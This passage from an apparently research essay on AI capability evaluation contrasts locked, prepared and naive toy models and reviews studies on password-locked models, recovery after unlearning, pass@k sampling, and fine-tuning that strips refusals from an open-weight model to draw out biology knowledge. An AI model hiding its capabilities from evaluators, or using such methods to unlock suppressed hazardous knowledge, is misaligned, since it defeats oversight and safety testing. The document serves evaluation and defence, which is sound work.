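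L can need as much training as P if its lock is strong enough. Suppose L treats each training sentence as evidence about whether to guess or answer properly. The right ending is eight times as likely if proper answers are wanted as if guesses are, so each sentence shifts the odds towards answering properly by a factor of eight, or 3 bits. If L starts with odds of 64 to 1 in favour of guessing, two sentences make the odds even. If its developers kept training the lock until the odds were 2²⁹⁰ to 1, L would need about 97 sentences, a total of about 290 bits.

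Real networks don't combine evidence so neatly, but the example shows that the amount of training needed to open a lock can depend on how thoroughly the lock was trained rather than on what is behind it. Some real locks are hard to open. Fine-tuning barely opened the one on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model.

The shape of the training curve doesn't distinguish the two cases. The stubborn L would absorb almost nothing per sentence from small training sets and much more from sets of about 100, which is the rise that Donoway and colleagues associate with teaching. A sudden fall in the loss doesn't distinguish them either. L's loss would stay near 3 bits for 97 sentences and then collapse, but the networks that learned parities also had a long flat stretch and then a sudden fall, and they had no hidden skill to unlock.

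Suppose instead that L's developers gave each noun its own lock, which opens when L is trained on one correct sentence with that noun. L would then seem to learn the 100 nouns one at a time, at 2.9 bits each, and its losses would match P's sentence by sentence. With the password, though, L would get every noun right before the training began. This kind of lock is unlike the ones Greenblatt and colleagues built, where unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. It may be rare in practice, but it shows that a record of training losses can't always distinguish the two cases.

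A well-prepared P can also need very little training. Suppose P has learned a sister language with the same verb rule and the same nouns in the same eight classes, but eight different endings. P has never been able to do the test, because it hasn't learned which new ending goes with which class. There are 40,320 ways to match eight endings to eight classes, so P needs only about 15 bits to identify the right one, and a few dozen sentences would almost certainly supply them. An evaluator who tried training sets of 50 sentences or more would see only a steady fall in bits per sentence and would probably conclude that P had already learned the language before this training.

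Whether P already knew it depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to find out whether P can sort nouns into classes, it is reasonable to say that P did know it and that the endings are only a matter of format. If it is a test of the language, the endings are part of what a speaker has to know. The amount of training needed is 15 bits on either view, so we can't use it to decide between them.

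Perhaps a better measure would avoid these problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on a task when it can use the model. The program may contain training data, changes to the parameters or a prompt, so the measure covers all three ways of counting and doesn't depend on any one training method. It also works for the locked model L, because a short program can insert the twelve-letter password, which is about 56 bits, however hard L is to fine-tune.

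But the P that learned the sister language needs only 15 bits plus a similar amount of code. So a model without the capability can be closer to good performance than a model that has it, even when we measure distance by the length of the shortest possible program. If we used this measure to decide which model had the skill, we would get the wrong answer, and no improvement in the training method could correct that.

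Nobody can calculate task complexity exactly, either. Any program that works sets an upper limit on the complexity, but there may be a shorter one that nobody has found. So, as with prompts, finding a short program is more informative than failing to find one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs of 151 kilobytes could adapt models with three to 32 billion parameters to perform strongly on some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. Models fresh from pretraining often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, whereas models with later training needed far shorter ones.

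They decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as "superficial", because they see no principled place to draw the line. A program of 151 kilobytes is tiny next to the model, but it holds about 1.2 million bits, over 4,000 times what P needs for its nouns, which leaves plenty of room for new facts.

A short program may also take a lot of work to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the search that produced it. Morris and colleagues' update fits in 26 bytes, but finding it took three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each. People have sometimes drawn out a latent capability long after a model's release, as *The Elicitation Game* notes, and the prompt they needed may have been short.

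The amount of training needed therefore measures how close a model is to a given level of performance by a particular route. It depends on the route, much as accessible support depends on a stated budget. For someone worried about misuse, how close the model is may matter more than whether it already had the skill. The P that needs 15 bits could be a more immediate danger than an L whose password nobody can find. But it would still be wrong to report that P "already had" the capability, and to find out whether a model did, an evaluator needs tests that don't rely on the amount of training.

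## Which tests show whether training recovered a capability or supplied it?

When a model answers correctly after training, the information behind its answers was either already in its parameters or in the training data. To look for the source, an evaluator can test the model on things the training data could not have taught it, sample many answers from the model before training and look for correct ones, or check whether the parts of the network that produce the answers after training were already present before it.

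### Facts that the training left out

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which they call unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. By their strict definition, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the model's parameters would have come out the same, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949.

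Nobody can change the year of an event and train the model again, so researchers used a practical substitute. They had the model unlearn a large set of facts, fine-tuned it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If fine-tuning raises the score on the facts it left out, the model must still have contained them after unlearning.

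Most of the experiments used Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, and four sets of facts:

- the years of twentieth-century events
- MMLU questions, which they grouped so that the training and test questions came from different subjects
- questions about hazardous biology and hacking, from a benchmark called WMDP
- invented birthdays, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning

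In each case they trained on 628 four-option multiple-choice questions and tested on 157 others. They also compared three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, another (RMU) disrupts the activations those facts produce, and the third trains the model on wrong answers.

For the three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining, retraining brought the held-out score back to at least 88% of the original model's. Retraining still recovered most of the held-out historical dates after RMU unlearning so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

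The 88% is a ratio of two scores, so it should be compared with the ratio that guessing would produce. If the original model scored 80%, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing among four options, for a "recovery rate" of 31%. The results were far above that.

As a direct control, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Its best score was 31.2%. This is slightly above chance, perhaps because they kept the best result from several learning rates and stages of training. In models that had learned the birthdays and then unlearned them, RMU had again only hidden the facts, but the recovery rate after the other two methods was below 35%. Either those methods had removed the birthdays or retraining couldn't recover them. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge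 from pretraining and easier to erase.

An earlier version of the birthday data gave the opposite result. A few names appeared twice with different dates, and retraining seemed to recover the birthdays after all three unlearning methods. After a reviewer's question, the researchers replaced the duplicates, and the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. The conclusion can therefore reverse if even a few of the facts are not independent.

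*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) retrained models on text even less related to the missing knowledge. Unlearning had cut one model's accuracy on biology questions from 69.6% to 11.7% with one method and 13.6% with another. Fine-tuning on general web pages raised the scores to 71.3% and 69.5%, and in most cases 100 training steps were enough. Web pages contain some biology, but 100 steps would hardly include enough to reteach the subject.

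### Half the nouns

The evaluator applies this test to L, P and N by training each model on sentences that use 500 of the thousand nouns and then scoring it only on the other 500. L's score should rise well above 12.5%. P and N may learn the training nouns perfectly, but they can only guess the classes of nouns they have never seen. A guesser would get about 62 of the 500 right, with a standard deviation of about seven, so even 100 right answers would be strong evidence of a hidden capability.

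The score also measures how much was hidden. A locked model that had learned only 600 of the thousand nouns should score about 65% on the held-out half, because it would know 60% of those nouns and guess on the rest. The evaluator can work backwards from 65% to the 600 nouns.

Unlike EDL, the held-out score doesn't depend on how hard the lock is to open. When the evaluator counted bits, the L that needed 97 sentences before it did better than chance looked like P. In the held-out test, she can use as many sentences as she likes, as long as none contains a held-out noun. Training can still overwrite the knowledge she is looking for, so she should try several learning rates on fresh copies of the model, as Deeb and Roger did.

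The test would fail if training had hidden each noun separately, because retraining on 500 of them would leave the other 500 hidden. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this weakness and tried to create such a case. They taught a model invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 82%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%, so they returned together even though the hiding was fairly selective. A model deliberately built to resist the test might behave differently.

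Skills are a more serious problem for the held-out test, because the parts of a skill follow from one another, so training on some of them can teach the rest. Nanda and colleagues trained a network from random parameters on 30% of the possible modular addition sums, and it then got nearly all the others right. The held-out test would wrongly suggest that the network could already do modular addition before training. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from their hazard set for this reason, and they doubt that anyone could divide an ability such as programming into independent halves.

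An evaluator can give the same training to a control model known to lack the skill. If the control fails on the held-out problems and the suspect model succeeds, the training alone doesn't explain the success. But the control has to be as well prepared to learn the skill as the suspect model. If the evaluator uses N as the control for P, P may do better on held-out problems only because it learns the rule faster.

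### Right answers before any training

The sampling test leaves the parameters alone. The evaluator draws many answers to each question and counts the question as solved if any of them is right. The share of questions solved in *k* attempts is called pass@*k*. If a model has probability *p* of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of solving it in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

The leaky version of L that produces a perfect page once in a thousand attempts would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one in 1,024 attempts. If such a page turns up before training, later training has only made perfect pages common.

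Researchers have used this test mainly to argue about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the right ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the percentages of new mathematics problems that one seven-billion-parameter model solved as its training went on:

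| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American math competition, the original model solved 23 with enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved 19 of those.

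Yue and colleagues conclude that this training does not give models new ways of reasoning. They also checked that the test can detect when training does add a capability. A model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the model it started from at every number of attempts.

### How many of those answers are luck?

A model that lacks a capability will still sometimes answer correctly by chance if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random would get 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts. A test on single case endings would be uninformative, because N would get nearly 99% of the questions right within 32 attempts. The evaluator needs either answers too long to guess, such as whole pages of endings, or an estimate of how often guessing would succeed. She should base that estimate on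 the model's own guesses, because real models favor some answers over others.

Yue and colleagues removed problems from AIME 2024 that could be solved by guessing. They had a model answer repeatedly without any reasoning and dropped the problems it occasionally got right. The original model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. They also read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Excluding one unclear case, five of the six problems had at least one sound solution. Programming problems provide better evidence because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

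Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, dispute how far luck explains the result. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

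The result depends on the judge. If it sometimes accepts bad reasoning, that should help the original model too, since any of that model's 1,024 attempts could be wrongly accepted. A judge that rejected sound but untidy reasoning would be a bigger problem, because the original model writes less tidily. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each solution several times, and they read some of the hardest cases themselves. However, they tested only a few models, and only on mathematics.

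*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a stated share of the attempts succeeds, and argues that this excludes models that rely on guessing. This is a good way to measure reliability but a poor way to look for latent capabilities. The leaky L succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so any demanding threshold would exclude it along with the guessers.

### Gains that disappear in the total

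A model may learn to solve new problems even when the total number it can solve falls, because it can lose the ability to solve more problems than it gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

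During training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. They explain that if even one succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem in 256 attempts, so more practice on it can't improve pass@256. But the practice makes the model's solutions less varied, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on two harder sets.

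This is surprising because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, when every attempt at a problem is wrong, there is no successful solution to reinforce. But in Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the training penalised wrong attempts, which made other answers more likely.

Some problems they call "unsolvable" may be ones the model solves only rarely. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If we drew two sets of 256 attempts from the same model, some problems would seem to become solvable and others to be lost. To show real gains, we therefore need to compare the trained model with repeated sets of attempts from the original model. Chen, Zheng and colleagues include a separate analysis of sampling noise.

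The same caution applies to the small changes in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). With 1,024 attempts at AIME 2025, training raised the number of problems one model solved from 23 to 25 and lowered another's from 20 to 18. On AIME 2024, the first model went from 27 to 25, but before training it had solved one of the two lost problems only three times and the other only once. On a set of 377 programming problems, training on mathematics and code together lowered the number solved from 238 to 228, with 22 problems lost and 12 gained.

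### Can reweighting ever create a skill?

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) tries to settle the dispute with a proof. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, one that solves 70 out of 100 problems and another that solves the remaining 30. If it uses each half the time, it solves 50% of problems in one attempt and practically all of them in 16. If training makes it choose the first strategy 99% of the time, it solves almost 70% in one attempt but only about 75% in 16. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any improvement in the single-attempt success rate makes at least one problem harder for the model to solve.

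The proof explains well why the curves cross. It can't show that reinforcement learning never teaches anything new, because it assumes that training changes only how often each strategy is chosen, not what a strategy can do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how the assumption could fail. If a solution takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it will succeed about once in a billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises that to 95% per step, it will succeed in 21% of attempts. The model could already do each step some of the time before this practice, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole solution, which is what Li and Liu call the barrier-crossing regime.

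Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models that had seen a few two-part problems to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had practised only the separate parts did not improve, which the paper describes as hard to reconcile with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on single skills, but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of solution. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that the outcome depends on how close the model already is to solving the task.

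Even a clear rise in pass@1,024 would not prove that training had taught the model something. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports such a rise early in the training of a trillion-parameter model, followed by a plateau while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. It describes the early phase both as expanding what the model can do and as unlocking latent capabilities, and the sampling test can't distinguish between the two. The original L, whose lock doesn't leak, would never produce a perfect page without its password. Once training opened the lock, its pass@1,024 would jump from zero to nearly 100%, even though its weights had encoded every noun from the start. As with prompts, correct answers that guessing can't explain are therefore much better evidence than failures.

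The sampling method can also hide rare answers. Yue and colleagues, like many researchers, sampled each word only from the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability. If the right word falls outside that group, the model will never produce it, however many attempts it gets.

### Old parts in new work

The third test is to find the parts of the network that matter after training and check whether they existed before. In the bracket experiments, attention heads from the first training were still important after the model learned English.

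An influential early example from image recognition is *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2020), which studied networks trained on many small tasks so that they could learn a new one from a few examples. In each task, the network sees one or five pictures of each of five unfamiliar kinds of object, then sorts new pictures into those kinds. Raghu and colleagues froze every layer except the last while the network learned the new task. Accuracy fell only slightly, from about 47% to 46% with one picture of each kind and from 63% to 61% with five. The network was relying almost entirely on features it already had.

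Yet the network could not have done the task before it saw the examples, because the five labels are arbitrary. It would have been right 20% of the time, by chance. It is like the P that knew a sister language and only had to learn which ending goes with which class. A network can therefore show almost complete reuse even if it had only a precondition before training.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) tested whether a model could keep track of which object is in which box. Llama-7B got about two-thirds of the questions right, and versions with extra training in arithmetic got about four-fifths. The researchers identified a set of attention heads that did the tracking in the original model and found that the same heads did most of it in the improved versions. They then copied activations from the improved versions into the original, which raised its accuracy.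 The arithmetic training had apparently improved a mechanism the model already had.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, a 2025 study by Ward and colleagues of how models backtrack from a failing approach, is harder to classify. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the activations of an ordinary Llama model. Adding it to the activations of a version fine-tuned on reasoning made that version backtrack more, but adding it to the original model did not make it backtrack. The original therefore contained something that the later behaviour uses, but not enough to produce it. That fits a precondition. It doesn't rule out a blocked capability, because Ward and colleagues think several directions may have to work together.

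These three studies all found reuse, though the models had the capability before training in one, lacked it in another and may have lacked it in the third. Reuse can occur even when a model lacked the capability, because a precondition only helps if the model reuses it. P's verb rule, for example, is one cause of its right answers after training but, in Lewis's terms, not a complete one.

Behavioural evidence of reuse is weaker still. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles and built expressions with shapes not seen in training, which suggests that they were reusing solutions to smaller parts. This doesn't show whether the models could already solve those parts before the training or learned to solve them during it.

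The test is more useful if the evaluator looks for what P lacks, which is the noun classes. She needs to know whether they are in parameters that the training changed. She could freeze most of the network, as Raghu and colleagues did, train the small remainder on half the nouns, and test the model on the other half. If it gets the classes of the held-out nouns right, those classes must have been in the network before the training, in either the frozen part or the remainder.

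### The pattern for L, P and N

The three tests should give these results for the models in their original form:

| | L | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pages in 1,024 attempts before training | None, unless the lock leaks | None | None |
| Score on held-out nouns after training on the others | High | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Parts present before training that do the work afterwards | Verb rule and noun classes | Verb rule | None |

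The held-out nouns identify L more reliably than either of the other tests. P and N have the same results in the first two rows, so to separate them the evaluator has to find the verb rule in P before training and show that P uses it afterwards. It is easier to measure how many sentences each needs to learn the 500 training nouns, and P should need fewer than N.

Two of the harder cases would still mislead her. An L with a separate lock on every noun would look like P in the first two rows. She might identify it from the third row if the noun classes can be read from its activations before training. The P that learned the sister language would look like L in the second and third rows. It learns the eight new endings from the training nouns and also gets the held-out nouns right, because it already encoded their classes.

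She can deal with the second case by training on nouns from only four of the eight classes and testing on nouns from the other four. L already knows the endings for those classes. The sister-language P can identify the four remaining endings by elimination, but it has to guess which belongs to which class, so it would average 25%. The result would be clear only if training did not also teach L that the other four endings are never right.

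## What should an evaluator test for in each case?

An evaluator rarely has time to run every test on every model, so she has to start with a guess about why the model failed. If something may be blocking the skill, she should look for conditions in which the model already succeeds. If her tests may be destroying the skill, she needs evidence she can gather without changing the model. If the model may lack the skill but be ready to learn it, she needs to know how much work it would take someone to teach it.

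The evaluator therefore has two questions to answer. Does the model already have the capability, and what resources would it take to produce a version that shows it? The first question distinguishes L from P, and the second distinguishes P from N. A test that answers one may not answer the other.

### If the skill may be blocked

To test whether a model is like L, the evaluator should start with the simplest changes. She can vary the wording, add worked examples, give the model tools or more time, and then fine-tune it lightly, continuing until the gains stop. She needs several kinds of method because L would still score 12.5% after a thousand rewordings that left out the password. If prompts, tools and fine-tuning all stop helping, that is better evidence that the capability is absent, but not proof.

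*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of this kind at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. An evaluator who tested only the release version would have recorded a zero on one set of free-answer biology questions, because the model refused to answer. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its score on a general science test intact. After further training in biology and web browsing, it scored above 20% on the biology questions, their rough baseline for human experts.

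They also found that further methods eventually added little. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the biology scores. In computer security, they trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger model and, separately, had it choose the best of several next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points.

The evaluator should report the strongest result, because an average depends on how many bad prompts she tried. But the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose she tries 50 useless prompts on a test of 100 questions with eight options each. They will average 12.5%, and the best will probably score about 20% by chance. She should therefore repeat the winning method on new questions and report that second score, along with the prompt, tools and training that produced it.

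Voudouris and colleagues object that provoking a model into a harmful response samples only a tiny, hand-picked range of circumstances. They are criticizing tests of propensities, and there the objection is sound, because a response to a contrived prompt is weak evidence of what the model tends to do. But one set of circumstances is enough to show a capability, provided that it doesn't supply the answer.

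A model can also score well without having the capability being tested. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judges each answer separately, without seeing the others. An evaluator who skips such checks may report a hidden capability when the model has only learned how people write multiple-choice tests.

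Some skills can't be tested directly because the task is too dangerous. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails catastrophically. This could work for a skill such as carrying out a long chain of steps. It would not work for arbitrary facts, since an evaluator can't infer from a model's knowledge of 500 harmless nouns whether it knows the class of a dangerous one.

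### If the test may do the damage

Fine-tuning can act as a reverse fink, as careless training does if it overwrites L's noun classes. More fine-tuning then makes the problem worse, so the evaluator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on changing the model.

The simplest such evidence is the training record. L's developers know it was trained on the test language, and P's developers know it wasn't. The record shows which explanation to take seriously, though not how much a model learned from its training data. Developers also usually save checkpoints, and one from before the lock might answer openly. If neither is available, the evaluator can record the original model's activations while it answers, or sample many answers from it before she trains anything.

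She can also check whether her training damages what the model already knows. Suppose L openly speaks French. She tests its French before and after fine-tuning on the case endings. If its French gets much worse, the training is causing damage, and L's failure on the endings means very little. If its French stays about the same, the failure is more informative, though the training could still have damaged only its knowledge of the noun classes.

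A model may instead answer badly because it detects signs of a test. Its parameters don't change, so its capability is masked rather than destroyed, and the evaluator should make the test look more like ordinary use.

### If the model may only be prepared

For a model like P, the evaluator fixes a level of performance, a training method and a kind of data. She trains fresh copies of the model on larger and larger datasets and notes the smallest one that brings a copy to that level. Then she does the same with a reference model like N. She has to tune the learning rate for each model separately, or P may seem better prepared only because the settings suit it.

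P's own figure shows who could afford to train it. The reference model's figure shows how much P's earlier training had already prepared it, which matters when the evaluator wants to predict whether the next model trained the same way will be prepared too.

Good reference models are expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on a version with material related to biological threats filtered out. Few evaluators could do this for a leading commercial model.

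OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining. As a stand-in for an unfiltered version, Wallace and colleagues used o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. The researchers suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they acknowledge as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents could help more than reinforcement learning did. We can't tell from this comparison which is right, because the models differ in other ways and half of a large body of text may still contain most of the facts.

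The evaluator should count everything an attacker would need, including data and expertise. O'Brien and colleagues' heaviest fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which many people could rent. The documents were much harder to get. The researchers used an existing set and cite a figure of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests. They expect good data to be a more serious obstacle for an attacker than computing, but say that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting data relates to the data's effect.

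### What each mistake costs

A false positive here means reporting the suspected case when it isn't there, and a false negative means missing it when it is.

| Suspected case | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | The developer restricts a harmless model or tries to remove knowledge it never had | Somebody with the right prompt or a few examples gets the skill at once |
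| Reverse fink | Evaluators go on looking for a skill that was never there | A damaged copy passes for evidence that the original is safe |
| Precondition | The developer retests too often or gives up useful training data | The developer expects a large project where a small one would do |

A false negative is worse when nobody can correct it. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. An evaluator should therefore demand stronger evidence before an open release.

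False positives also have drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a later stage. They saw no loss in general ability, but warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

An evaluator could also mistake a latent capability for a latent precondition, or the reverse. She would be right that the model is a concern, but she might recommend a safeguard that doesn't work.

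### Whose budget?

The judgement depends on how much training someone can do. In the smaller version of the test language, with 100 nouns, for example, L needed two training sentences, P needed 200 and N needed 1,000.

| What somebody has | L | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| The password | Within reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 50 training sentences | Within reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
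| 300 training sentences | Within reach | Within reach | Out of reach |
| 1,000 training sentences | Within reach | Within reach | Within reach |

"Within reach" means close to full marks. With 50 sentences, P would know about a quarter of the nouns and score about 34%. That might already be enough for some purposes, so the evaluator has to choose the score that counts as within reach with the purpose in mind.

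The table ranks the models by how many sentences each one needs, and the ranking would change with other versions of L and P. Somebody with 50 sentences could not unlock an L that needs 97, but could teach the language to the P that learned a sister language with the same noun classes.

#### Prompting only

If users can only send prompts, L is a concern when somebody could guess, find or leak its password. P lacks the capability, but a user might still get the right endings from it by explaining the verbs and listing the noun classes in the prompt.

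O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in their filtered models. They wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on a research paper's summary, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. The researchers point out that a person who can find such a text could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. An evaluator should still test the model with the search tools and documents its users will have.

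#### Fine-tuning through a provider

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developers' computers without giving them its parameters. The developers can then limit the amount of training and inspect the data. A limit of 50 training sentences would protect P but not L.

Inspecting the data also works better for P, because teaching it the language requires sentences in that language, which a filter could recognise. The data that unlock L may look harmless. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit-breaking soon stopped suppressing biology knowledge in the models where it had been used, but the models trained on filtered data knew no more about biological threats than before. The evaluator should therefore fine-tune the model through the same service a customer would use, on both harmless data and data about the skill.

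#### Open weights

Once anyone can download the parameters, there is no limit on training and nobody inspects the data. The relevant budget is that of the best-equipped person who might plausibly misuse the model. (A stolen model raises the same problem.)

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own methods to train gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The trained model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on one internal biology test and lower on the others. On biology tests from SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models were about equal on average. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to adding web browsing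 and removing refusals, which had hidden what the model could already do.

On the security tests, by contrast, the model hadn't refused, so there was no refusal to remove. Training on 264 practice puzzles raised its score on the hardest ones only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, it completed none of the tasks without hints. Its mistakes were mostly general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. This looks more like a missing skill than a blocked one, and the researchers couldn't teach it on this budget. But 264 puzzles is a small training set, and someone with better data might do more.

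The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest puzzles to solve three-quarters of them. Somebody searching public software for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but somebody attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

An open model also stays available while methods improve. The evaluator can test only the methods that exist at release, so she should leave a margin for later methods that need fewer resources.

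#### The developer's own further training

The developer has the largest budget and may teach the skill without intending to. If the next round of training happens to include text in the test language, P will learn the noun classes. Its earlier result of 12.5% will then be out of date, so the evaluator has to test again.

Retesting tells her when the skill has arrived. To get some warning, she would need to predict it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to do this with models that still scored at chance. They described the flat stretch and the later climb in terms of the pretraining loss:

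score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*.

Here *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to climb, and *A* is how steeply it climbs after that. When they fine-tuned each checkpoint on the task, the climb began at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. More fine-tuning data moved it further still. They fitted this shift with

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, α and *C* come from fitting the curve to the results. Setting *D* to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt then gives a prediction of when the skill will appear *without* fine-tuning.

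They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with three billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with seven billion and 13 billion. On MMLU and the GSM8K word problems, they could predict when scores would start to rise from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. On a test of everyday reasoning and one of grammar, they needed about half. A developer whose next model uses four times as much compute would be warned at best one model before scores start to rise, and would get no warning if the next model uses ten times as much.

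The method also has to account for gains unrelated to the skill. A model that always gives the most common answer in the GSM8K training data gets 2.6% right, so Snell and colleagues included an optional term for the small improvement that fine-tuning gives even to models that can't do the task.

They leave open why fine-tuning makes performance start to climb earlier. It might reveal a capability that was already there, or it might speed up a change that pretraining would have made later. The forecast can be accurate either way, so it is useful as a warning but doesn't show whether the capability is already present. The models were also small, and the tasks were ones that ordinary benchmarks cover. On a harder set of programming problems, the researchers predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, but they couldn't check because the largest one available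 had 70 billion.

### What rules and developers ask for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the accompanying Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). One chapter of the code applies only to the most advanced models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives its full text.

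The chapter deals most directly with whether a model already has a capability. Companies that sign it must use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, to reduce the risk of missing a capability or being deceived by the model. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools the model will have in use. Evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. With this access, they can look for a hidden skill without retraining the model. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

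But it doesn't distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one. An attacker with 300 sentences could teach P the language. If "elicitation" covers only what the model already has, an evaluator could match the attacker's elicitation abilities and still miss that risk. A separate provision partly fills this gap by requiring a company's safeguards to hold up against fine-tuning attacks.

Other provisions require a company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow both for capabilities the company's tests failed to bring out, which suits L, and for improvements after the assessment, which suits P. The company must also run lighter tests at set points, which it can define by the amount of training, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far.

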